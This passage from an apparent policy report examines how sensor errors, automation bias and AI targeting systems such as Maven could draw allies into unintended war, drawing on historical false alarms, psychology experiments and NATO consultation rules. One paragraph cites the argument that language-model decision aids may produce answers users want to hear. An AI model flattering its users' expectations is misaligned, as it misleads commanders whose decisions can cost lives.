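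Historians disagree about that worry. A 1984 American estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. The 1990 report took their fear much more seriously, but the historian Simon Miles has argued more recently that the two sides were not close to war. The files establish that allies supplied information to the programme, but not that its model caused the alert. They also suggest that an ally's doubts are of little use if the ally cannot safely express them.

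### Przewodów, November 2022

On the afternoon of 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain-drying site in the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two men. The village is about six kilometres from the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky also blamed Russia and called the strike an attack on collective security.

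Poland raised the readiness of some units and considered asking for consultations under Article 4. But a NATO surveillance aircraft had tracked the missile, CNN reported, and the alliance shared the radar data with Poland. President Biden said within hours that the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. By the middle of the next day, Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, had both said that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Poland did not invoke Article 4, and the Associated Press withdrew its report.

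In this case, shared sensors stopped the error. NATO had almost a day to interpret the data because nothing obliged Poland to fire back and no second missile followed. The first public explanation had come from Ukraine, a partner with a strong interest in blaming Russia. Zelensky may well have believed what he said, since Russia had fired dozens of missiles that afternoon. In a 2025 interview, however, Duda agreed that Ukraine had pressed Poland to blame Russia, and said Ukraine had an interest in bringing a NATO country into the war. His remark describes an attempt to use an accident for entrapment, though it is one participant's recollection.

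### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. He told the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons. The BND passed summaries of his interviews to the American Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about a hundred reports in 2000 and 2001. The BND did not let American officers question him until 2004.

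In 2005, an American commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that nearly all American intelligence on the mobile factories came from this one man. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had described the factories to the UN Security Council in February 2003 and mentioned other sources who seemed to confirm the story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled one of those sources a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts who read it could still count him as a second witness.

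Some allies had doubts about al-Janabi, the source code-named Curveball. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said a German official warned him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be inventing things. Drumheller said he passed the warning on, but George Tenet, the CIA's director, denied receiving it. British intelligence also had reservations. Al-Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

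Germany, which had supplied the false reports, opposed the invasion of Iraq and sent no troops. Britain, Australia and Poland took part. The reports helped the American government justify the war to these allies and to the public, but the American government had been preparing to fight for other reasons as well, and the allied governments had their own motives for joining. The Curveball case is therefore better evidence that a shared error can support a decision to fight than that it can cause one.

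### Two buildings on old maps

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July. The CIA had meant to bomb a Yugoslav military supply agency and had its street address. An officer estimated the building's position from addresses on parallel streets and chose the wrong building, about 300 metres away.

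Other officials then checked the target against maps and databases. The embassy had moved to that site in 1996, but none of the maps showed it there, and the lists of buildings to avoid still had its old address, so each check appeared to confirm the target. One intelligence officer suspected that it was the wrong building and telephoned colleagues in the days before the strike, but no one called it off.

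The allies had little chance to catch the mistake because the United States planned B-2 missions through its own channels instead of NATO's common system. Diplomats from several allied countries probably knew where the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was, but nobody had asked them. The allies still shared the consequences. The Chinese government condemned NATO as well as the United States, and crowds in Beijing attacked the British embassy along with the American one. China did not use force, and the United States later paid compensation, but Chinese officials never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

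An outdated record may also explain the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iran put the death toll at 168 or more, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that US Central Command found, in a preliminary assessment, that American intelligence maps did not show the building had become a school.

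AI's role is unclear. American forces were using the Maven Smart System to choose targets in Iran, and Klare writes that the school was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But American officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed "human error in wartime". As of late March, Chatham House had found no confirmation that anyone had used AI to plan the strike. These accounts are compatible if people failed to update the map, software put the building on a list, and other people approved it without further checks. The officials also had a reason to defend a system their campaign depended on.

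There is no public evidence that an ally supplied the wrong record, checked the target, or came closer to war because of the strike, although Israel was already fighting alongside the United States. The case still matters to other allies because NATO has bought its own version of Maven. If NATO members import one another's lists of protected buildings, an ally with a newer map could correct an error like this one, but if they all import the same old map, they will all have the school marked as a barracks.

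### Did allies spread the errors or stop them?

| Case | What erred | What allies did | Time until correction | Was an ally drawn closer to war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Radar mistook the moon for missiles | A Canadian officer reportedly ended the alert | Minutes | Briefly: Canada, through NORAD |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data entered the live display | Received the warning automatically; Canadian fighters may have taken off | Six to eight minutes | Briefly: Canada |
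| NORAD, June 1980 | A circuit inserted false numbers | Canada was on the message circuit; its response is unknown | Minutes | No evidence |
| RYaN, 1980s | Officers reported signs they did not believe | East Germany supplied indicators | Never clearly corrected | Perhaps: East Germany and Poland |
| Przewodów, 2022 | Early reports blamed Russia | Shared radar data contradicted them | Under a day | Briefly: Poland |
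| Curveball, 2000–03 | An informant lied | Germany passed on his claims and restricted access to him | After the invasion | Partly: states that joined the invasion |
| Belgrade, 1999 | Maps and databases were out of date | Had little chance to check | After the strike | China also blamed them, but used no force |
| Minab, 2026 | Maps were probably out of date | No known part | After the strike | No evidence |

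Allies stopped an error when they had separate information and a way to use it. Slemon knew or could ask where Khrushchev was, and NATO had its own track of the missile that hit Przewodów. In 1979 the alliance connection spread the false warning, and American officers corrected it with direct sensor data. The restrictions around Curveball and the B-2 missions kept out people who might have noticed the mistakes, so they did not make the information safer to rely on.

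More time to assess a warning helps only if someone uses it to look for independent evidence. The officers at NORAD got the answer right in a few minutes because they could check another sensor and had no wish to find an attack. The agencies handling Curveball had about three years and still got it wrong. The analysts who believed him had no direct access to him, and his story fit what their government already thought.

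The quick corrections all came in peacetime, or at least when no government wanted to strike immediately. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that the great powers avoided war during the Cold War through successful, "and sometimes barely successful", management of continuous danger, and that they often had hours to decide. NORAD's officers had much less time, but they were waiting to see whether missiles would arrive. In the invented case, the border state's commander has ten minutes to decide, and the target may drive away.

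None of these cases involved AI in the modern sense, except possibly Minab, where AI's role is disputed. Some of the old errors were easier to recognise than a classifier's would be. In June 1980, the number of missiles displayed changed at random, and different screens showed different attacks. If a classifier mislabelled forty trucks, the wrong label would look like a correct one, and every ally would receive the same label.

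The collection is also uneven because some errors leave more evidence than others. A false warning that ends well may produce an inquiry, memoirs and declassified memoranda, and a bombed embassy is impossible to hide. A wrong warning that makes an ally slightly more hostile, or a mistaken strike on an empty field, may leave no record. Even in NORAD's case, the best documented of all, a false alert on 28 May 1980 remained unknown to the public until 2012, when the National Security Archive published a memorandum that mentioned it.

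## Do people accept a machine's wrong answer?

NORAD's officers rejected false warnings within minutes, but the officials who checked the Belgrade target approved the wrong building. Psychologists have studied such decisions by giving people a machine that sometimes makes mistakes and counting how often they accept its wrong answers.

A person makes a commission error by acting on a machine's wrong advice, and an omission error by missing something the machine did not flag. In the invented case, the border state's commander makes a commission error when he fires on the forty "rocket launchers", which starts the war. The drone video shows that they are folded bridge sections. If an analyst in the host state never opens the video because the software has not marked the label as doubtful, she makes an omission error and misses a chance to prevent the war.

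### Students in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors in 1999. They had 80 students do a simplified version of a pilot's work on a computer. The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched several gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and other instruments were always right.

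Each session contained 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, found that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the wrong recommendation an average of 3.92 times out of six, and almost a quarter followed it every time.

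The students estimated that about 82 per cent of the aid's recommendations were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who thought it gave more bad recommendations made fewer errors of both kinds. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more of both, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But the researchers asked about responsibility afterwards, so some students may have said this to explain why they had stopped checking.

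Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Yet students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An armed force's average results could similarly improve while its staff became much worse at noticing the system's rare mistakes.

A good record can make people more likely to accept a machine's wrong answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which concluded that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. If a classifier has labeled vehicles correctly all summer, its operators may therefore check its labels too little during a military exercise. If a warning system's few alarms have all been false, its staff could instead learn to dismiss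 a real one.

Workload and time pressure also matter, because staff may not have the attention or time to check the machine's answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, regard the influence of task difficulty and time limits as well established. In their experiment on identifying aircraft, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These changes may have been reasonable, since someone who cannot see an aircraft clearly has good reason to take advice.

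### Would a second person catch the error?

Skitka's group repeated the task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Both students in a pair had to watch for events while one flew and the other did arithmetic problems. The pairs did no better than the individuals. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations.

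Those 1.85 events are about 31 per cent of the six. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss an event about 10 per cent of the time, so a pair should have missed about 0.6 of the six. The researchers found no such improvement. One possible reason is social loafing, which means making less effort in a group. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

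Students trained about automation bias itself followed an average of 2.59 wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary instructions. Neither ordering students to verify every recommendation nor adding the word "Verify" to the screen clearly improved results. In the published version of the study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that even the successful training did not reduce omission errors. Alberdi et al. (2009) suggest that this may be because apparent over-reliance has several causes, and training does not address all of them.

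An alliance might hope that several national headquarters would do better than two students. Suppose three of them check every target in turn, and each catches 80 per cent of errors. If the checks are independent, the share of errors that gets through is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 per cent. If the second and third headquarters assume that the first has checked and simply approve its work, 20 per cent gets through, which is 25 times as many. The file would show three approvals in either case.

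Partial checking also lets many more errors through. If the second and third headquarters each do a proper check only half the time, each passes on 60 per cent of the errors it receives. The three headquarters together then let through 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 7.2 per cent, of errors, nine times as many as with three full checks. These figures are invented. Even three diligent headquarters would let through more than 0.8 per cent if they all used the same faulty model or, as in Belgrade, the same outdated maps.

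### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment involved 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

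People with a moderate AI background relied on the AI most. They changed their answers after its advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make staff trust AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

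These percentages include changes from wrong to right, so they do not show how often people accepted a wrong answer. Many participants also had good reason to want help, since on average they identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. Those who got all five right later changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

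In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

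The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. The cadets had also entered a selective academy and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar, and either difference could have contributed. The test covered only commission errors, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice.

Both groups appeared to reject good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. In about 45 per cent of the trials analysed, the AI was right and the participant did not switch. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are close to the 524 one would expect if they had counted every easy round with AI advice. If they did, some cadets who "rejected" good advice had been right from the start.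 The figures for accepting bad advice would also be too low, because a participant whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to the AI's wrong answer.

### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the largest of the recent military studies, and it found aversion rather than automation bias. The researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*.

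Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. But the experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in a person, and a soldier who trusts a machine less than a colleague can still approve many of its mistakes. The participants also knew that their choices would not kill anyone. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

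Shereshevsky is more worried about volume, and gives the example of an AI system that produces fifty targets a day when a human process might find a hundred in a year. Even careful staff would approve some mistakes at that pace. The US Army in Europe expects to handle 1,500 targets a day. If 5 per cent of those were wrong and staff accepted wrong ones at the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent, staff would approve about six wrong targets a day.

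In an Australian experiment, AI labels made no measurable difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and had them decide whether to shoot. Some films had correct labels on the objects in view, some had wrong labels and some had none.

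The trainees seem to have relied on what they saw, sometimes wrongly. In one set of films they made more wrong decisions when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, and a correct label did not help. Dobos and colleagues had warned them that labels could be wrong, so they may have ignored the labels altogether. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. A trainee who can see the stranger is also better able to judge a label than an officer who receives only a symbol on a map.

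Surveys suggest that American officers are cautious too. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported that US service members doubted the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a major power. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), a separate survey of officers at two American war colleges, found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on its technical details, intended use and oversight. These surveys measured attitudes, and an officer who expresses doubt on a questionnaire may still follow the machine with ten minutes to decide.

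Language models could change how readily officers accept a wrong answer, because officers can question them and get fluent replies. Erskine and Miller argue that people mistake this fluency for reasoned judgement and may defer to the model more. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, add that such a system may produce answers its users want to hear, and that people scrutinise an answer less when it fits their expectations. A commander who already expected an attack might then mistake such an answer for confirmation. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiments with the cadets and the Australian trainees cannot test them, because those participants received only a fixed recommendation or label.

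### The Tornado and the Patriot

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery, a ground unit that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a summary of the British inquiry, states that the battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. These missiles home in on radars, so the American crew would have believed their battery was under attack.

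Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the inquiry had found the battery was following its rules for self-defence. The inquiry also found several contributory factors, including the failure of the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers a radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the inquiry suspected a power fault, although the equipment had appeared normal to the Tornado's crew. *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (The Register, 2004) quotes the minister on another factor, the Patriot's "wide classification criteria", which apparently allowed the software to classify too many kinds of object as anti-radiation missiles.

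FlightGlobal adds that the inquiry criticised the Patriot's rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. The battery was in "autonomous mode" because of the state of its communications equipment. This seems to mean it was operating separately from the wider air-defence network, since its operators still fired the missile.

The Patriot crew made a commission error by acting on a wrong classification. Automation bias in the ordinary sense explains only part of this, because the crew's rules told them to defend themselves against the threat the system reported. Horowitz and Kahn write that established practice favoured the system's automated settings, and they count two Patriot accidents in 2003 that killed three people in total. More sceptical operators might have saved the Tornado, but so might narrower classification criteria, different rules or a working link to someone who knew where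 British aircraft were.

The US Navy has a comparable system, Aegis, which helps warships track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the two in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET concludes in its summary that organisations can use the same kind of technology differently because of their doctrine, training and certification, and that these choices can build automation bias into their routines.

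The Navy's approach has not prevented every disaster. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues in the West Point study, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Training people simply to be more suspicious of machines would not prevent both this mistake and the Patriot crew's, which was to trust a wrong classification.

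Part of the contrast between the two services could arise because a ship and a land battery face different threats and have different amounts of time to respond. The contrast still suggests a difficulty for alliances, because allies can buy identical software without sharing the habits that determine how people use it. One NATO headquarters might treat a recommendation from Maven as an order to prepare a strike, while another with the same version might treat it as a lead for an analyst to investigate.

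### When the machine belongs to an ally

People are known to sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice and sometimes reject its good advice. None of the experiments described above compared an ally's machine with a country's own, so any claim about how ownership would change either tendency is an inference.

Officers might check an ally's system less because they assume the ally has tested it. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6 per cent of the time when it was said to be still in testing. They could not verify either description. An officer who receives an ally's assurance without the test results is in much the same position, and may also be reluctant to offend a powerful partner by doubting that assurance.

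Shared ownership could weaken the sense of responsibility too. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend making a specific person accountable for each engagement with an AI-generated target, but a formal rule may not be enough. In an experiment with airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Some pilots also "remembered" cues that had never appeared, so an ally investigating a mistaken strike could not safely rely on an officer's memory of what he had checked.

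There are also reasons to expect more distrust. The Israeli personnel were more sceptical of the AI when they had less detail, and allies often withhold detail to protect their sources. A French officer who worries about dependence on Palantir may check Maven's recommendations more carefully than an American who has used it for years. The Small Wars Journal article on algorithmic errors recommends that displays show which partner supplied the data and when it last updated its sensors. This would help an officer see that four identical labels came from one drone, but the article includes no test of whether officers would use the information.

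Trust in AI probably also varies among allies. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research that found large cultural differences in attitudes to AI. They allowed for differences between countries but did not publish a rate of reliance for each one, so their results cannot show which allies trust AI most.

A sceptical ally may not offset a trusting one if either can fire alone. Suppose four officers from different countries independently judge the same wrong label, and each has an 8.3 per cent chance of accepting it, the cadets' rate. If all four must agree before anyone fires, the chance that the label leads to a strike is about 1 in 21,000. If any one of them may fire alone, the chance is about 29 per cent, and it rises to about 37 per cent if one of the four instead accepts wrong labels at the civilians' rate of 18.2 per cent.

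## Could a crisis escalate before the allies have consulted?

Whether one officer's mistake leads to a strike depends on who else must agree before anyone fires. NATO's 32 governments make joint decisions in the North Atlantic Council, where each has an ambassador. The Council decides by consensus without voting, so a single member can block a decision by objecting. On urgent matters, the secretary general can circulate a draft that takes effect unless a member objects by a deadline.

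These rules govern only what the members do as an alliance. Each government still commands its own forces and may defend itself. The border state's commander in the invented case would need authority from his own government, but not from the Council.

NATO's commanders also have some authority to act without consulting the allies first. The alliance keeps a list of crisis measures, such as raising the readiness of units, and its top commander may order some of them without asking the Council. Allied fighter jets are ready day and night to intercept unidentified aircraft and take off without waiting for a meeting.

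NATO has given its commanders more authority to act without waiting for political leaders when it expected to have less time. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* recounts that until 1978 the alliance expected about 30 days' notice of a Soviet-led invasion, which would give its leaders a week to decide what to do. Soviet modernisation then cut the expected notice to 14 days and the time for deliberation to four. In response, NATO let senior commanders order more defensive measures when political leaders could not decide in time. When it later developed defences against ballistic missiles, it considered letting lower-level commanders fire interceptors under agreed rules, because a missile would arrive before governments could confer.

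### Minutes and days

A ballistic missile launched at the angle that carries it furthest takes roughly

T = √(2R/g)

to reach its target, where R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air resistance, the time the engine burns and the curve of the Earth, so it suits only short ranges. The table compares the results with the speed of other weapons and of the alliance itself.

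| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missile travels 200 km | 3 minutes |
| Ballistic missile travels 500 km | 5 minutes |
| Staff prepare a target with AI | Minutes, according to the US Army in Europe |
| The border state's commander decides | 10 minutes |
| Cruise missile travels 500 km at 800 km/h | 38 minutes |
| Attack drone travels 500 km at 180 km/h | Nearly 3 hours |
| The Council holds an urgent meeting | The same day to four days later, in recent cases |
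| Allies agree on a new joint policy | Not reached after 11 days, in the latest Polish case |

The Council would not have time for a useful discussion of a short-range missile in flight, even if it were already in session, though it might have time to discuss a slow drone. The US Army's claim about AI is about preparing targets faster, not about how long governments need to approve a strike. A commander could therefore have a target ready long before the allies have decided whether to attack at all.

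### How NATO has answered drones and missiles

Allied forces responded to two Russian incursions in September 2025 before the North Atlantic Council met to discuss them. On the night of 9–10 September, about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down, and an Italian radar aircraft helped to track them. The Council consulted under Article 4 later on 10 September. On 19 September, three Russian fighters spent about twelve minutes in Estonian airspace. Allied jets intercepted them without firing, and the Council met four days later.

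The pattern continued in 2026, when the Council met on 12 August to discuss violations of Polish and Romanian airspace (NATO, 2026). In September the alliance shot down a drone over Lithuania (Euronews, *NATO 'committed and ready' after shooting down drone over Lithuania*, 2026). Two months later its jets had permission to fire on another drone, but tried twice to shoot it down and failed (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026).

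The incursion into Poland on 20 November 2026 took longer to interpret. B.T.'s *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026) reported three Russian missiles, while Kommersant's *Rapporteur* (2026) reported two missiles and a drone. Popa's *Consiliul NATO caută măsuri concrete după incursiunea unei rachete* (2026) reported that a Polish provincial governor had described one cruise missile and two jet-powered drones. By the time the Council held an extraordinary meeting on 23 November, investigators had wreckage from three places to examine, which was much more evidence than a commander watching a radar screen would have had.

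Poland asked its allies to agree to shoot down Russian drones over Ukraine, before they reached allied territory. On 1 December the secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the allies had not agreed unanimously on this, according to Anadolu's *NATO*. His office also seems wary of too many emergency consultations. Kommersant, citing another outlet's unnamed sources, reported that the office had urged members to use Article 4 sparingly so that it would not lose its meaning.

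NATO has used force quickly against intruders over its own territory but has moved slowly on anything beyond that. None of these intrusions led it to strike Russia. This record is reassuring about how allied governments tend to behave, but in each case the intruders had landed, left or fallen before the North Atlantic Council met, as at Przewodów in 2022. Nobody had to decide within minutes whether to hit a target on Russian soil.

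### Does AI leave less time to talk?

Lin-Greenberg argues that AI will leave allies less time to consult, because adversaries with faster command systems can act sooner and allies with faster sensors will find targets that they must attack quickly or lose. In one American exercise, a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it. The network automatically directed another sensor to look more closely, and AI then helped choose a destroyer to attack the ship. At the strategic level, Lin-Greenberg imagines allies receiving a warning that a rival is about to move its mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons. They would have little time to debate before the launchers dispersed and became harder to find.

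Better detection can also give the allies more time. Suppose W is the time between the first detectable sign of an attack and its arrival, D is the time needed to notice and process that sign, and A is the time needed to carry out a response. The time left for talking is

C = W − D − A

If W is 60 minutes, D is 30 and A is 10, the allies have 20 minutes to consult. If AI cuts D to 5 minutes, they have 45. But if the adversary's AI lets it attack after 25 minutes of visible preparation, the allies have 10 minutes, even with D at 5. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones that would show which effect is larger.

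The argument about fleeting targets assumes that the allies choose to strike before the target moves. If a launcher drives out of its garrison, they may lose sight of it, but they can let it go and prepare to intercept whatever it fires. They cannot put off the deadline set by a missile already flying towards a city. In the hypothetical case, the commander has ten minutes partly because he believes rockets are coming and partly because the column may move. Better air defences and shelters for his troops would give him less reason to hurry.

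The RSIS commentary on China's exercises around Taiwan points out that governments often need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what an event means. They may raise readiness or send more surveillance aircraft while they are still unsure, and an opponent may mistake these steps for preparations to attack. Even a meeting with allies may convince the opponent that a coalition is forming against it, and a public emergency session could make it more anxious than a quiet telephone call.

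### Paralysis, or one ally acting alone?

A consensus rule makes a quick joint decision unlikely if every government needs persuading. If each of the 32 members has a 98 per cent chance of agreeing to a response in the time available, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.98³², or about 52 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it falls to about 3 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so the true chance could be much higher, especially after an obvious attack.

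Even if the Council is deadlocked, a single member can still act. The more members that are free to strike alone, the greater the chance that one of them will. Deadlock can also make this more likely, because a frontier government that expects no decision from Brussels has less reason to wait for one.

Disagreement about the software could widen the gap between cautious and impatient allies. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 40 per cent of Poles and 43 per cent of Turks said they trusted AI, compared with 21 per cent of Canadians. A government that distrusts an AI warning would probably want longer to check it. The survey is old and covered the public rather than officers, so it only suggests that such differences may exist.

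Recent incidents suggest an alliance that is slow to act more than a member that is reckless. Poland asked for agreement to fire over Ukraine, and by 1 December there was no report that it had fired without that agreement. There is little evidence on whether other members would follow one that acted alone. But if the adversary then retaliated, they would be deciding whether to defend an ally under attack, and perhaps their own bases too.

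### South Korea's plan to strike first

South Korea's Kill Chain plan, adopted in the early 2010s, is meant for a case in which a few minutes' delay could lead to many deaths. If South Korean forces saw signs of an imminent North Korean missile attack, they would destroy the missiles before launch. Officials originally aimed to complete the sequence in 30 minutes: one minute to detect the threat, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to strike.

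Three minutes is too short for a serious discussion with the United States, which keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea. North Korea could respond to a South Korean strike by attacking American bases, much as the adversary in the hypothetical case attacked the host state's airfield. It also has a reason to respond quickly. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces, and its leaders might not be able to tell a strike on a few launchers from the start of such an attack.

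The warning data that South Korea, Japan and the United States have exchanged since 2023 concern missiles already in flight, so South Korea needs earlier signs, such as a launcher leaving its shelter, to decide when to strike first. It has its own spy satellites but also relies on American intelligence, so the United States could supply part of the evidence for a strike it had not approved. A launcher might leave its shelter to attack, to train or to avoid being hit, and software could find it faster without making the reason any clearer.

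South Korea has commanded its own forces in peacetime since 1994, but an American general would command the combined forces in a war. Neither arrangement clearly covers a strike that starts the war, so the chain of command does not determine whether the allies would consult first. Supporters of Kill Chain, South Korea's preemptive strike plan, argue that the threat of a strike deters North Korea from preparing an attack. South Korea has never carried out the plan, so neither its deterrent effect nor its risk of escalation has been tested directly.

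The closest precedent is South Korea's planned retaliation after North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong in November 2010, killing four South Koreans. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, later wrote that South Korea's original plans were disproportionately aggressive, and that American leaders spent days on the telephone with their counterparts to calm things down. They had time to do this because the shelling had stopped. Afterwards South Korea's defence minister told front-line troops to return fire first and report later, and in 2013 South Korea and the United States signed a joint plan for answering such attacks.

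### What Kunertova's experts feared

Kunertova's study of AI in NATO also examined how fighting that involves AI might escalate. It began with a review of published documents and interviews with experts. Policy specialists and scholars then tested the initial conclusions at a closed workshop in Washington, and Kunertova used the results to write future scenarios.

The workshop considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. Participants compared seven possible responses:

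- They tended to put diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, first, and often wanted both together.
- Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, came next.
- They saw economic sanctions as useful only in the medium term.
- They thought a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics was the least likely response and the most escalatory, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

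The main finding was that how escalatory an attack seemed depended on the target, the physical damage and whether people died, and that AI did not in itself make an attack more escalatory. Participants regarded enemy troops nearby as more escalatory than a swarm of AI-powered drones. But they thought the speed and opacity of AI could make unintended escalation more likely, because leaders under time pressure may rely on outputs they do not understand.

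This was a discussion among experts, not an experiment. Kunertova does not give the number of participants or their individual rankings, and nobody in the room had lost soldiers or citizens. Still, the finding is worrying for the error route. If effects matter more than means, the adversary will respond to the deaths of the engineers in its bridging trucks, and explaining that a classifier mislabelled them may count for little. Kunertova advises NATO not to shift its own red lines when an opponent blames an AI-enabled attack on an accident or a loss of control, and an adversary could adopt the same rule towards NATO.

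### Authority given in advance

To avoid paralysis, Kunertova recommends that the allies agree beforehand on what would trigger a response and give commanders the authority to act. The study did not test whether this would work, but the reasoning is plausible. Governments can write the rules calmly, with legal advice and months to debate them. A commander who is already authorized to shoot down an incoming missile has less reason to attack its launcher before it fires. He also doesn't have to worry that a request for permission will go unanswered.

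The drawback of pre-delegation for the other allies is that they must raise any objections before anyone knows the facts. Suppose all four governments in the invented case had approved a rule that let a commander fire on rocket launchers moving into firing positions. None of them would have thought the rule outrageous. On the night, forty bridging trucks mislabelled as launchers would meet its conditions, and the host state would already have consented to the strike. Lin-Greenberg adds that junior commanders may use force in ways their political leaders did not want, and that rivals gain more opportunities to provoke them with false information.

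How much this matters depends on what the commander may do. Let p be the chance that a warning is correct, L the loss if he waits and it is correct, and M the loss if he fires and it is wrong. Firing has the lower expected loss when

p > M ÷ (L + M)

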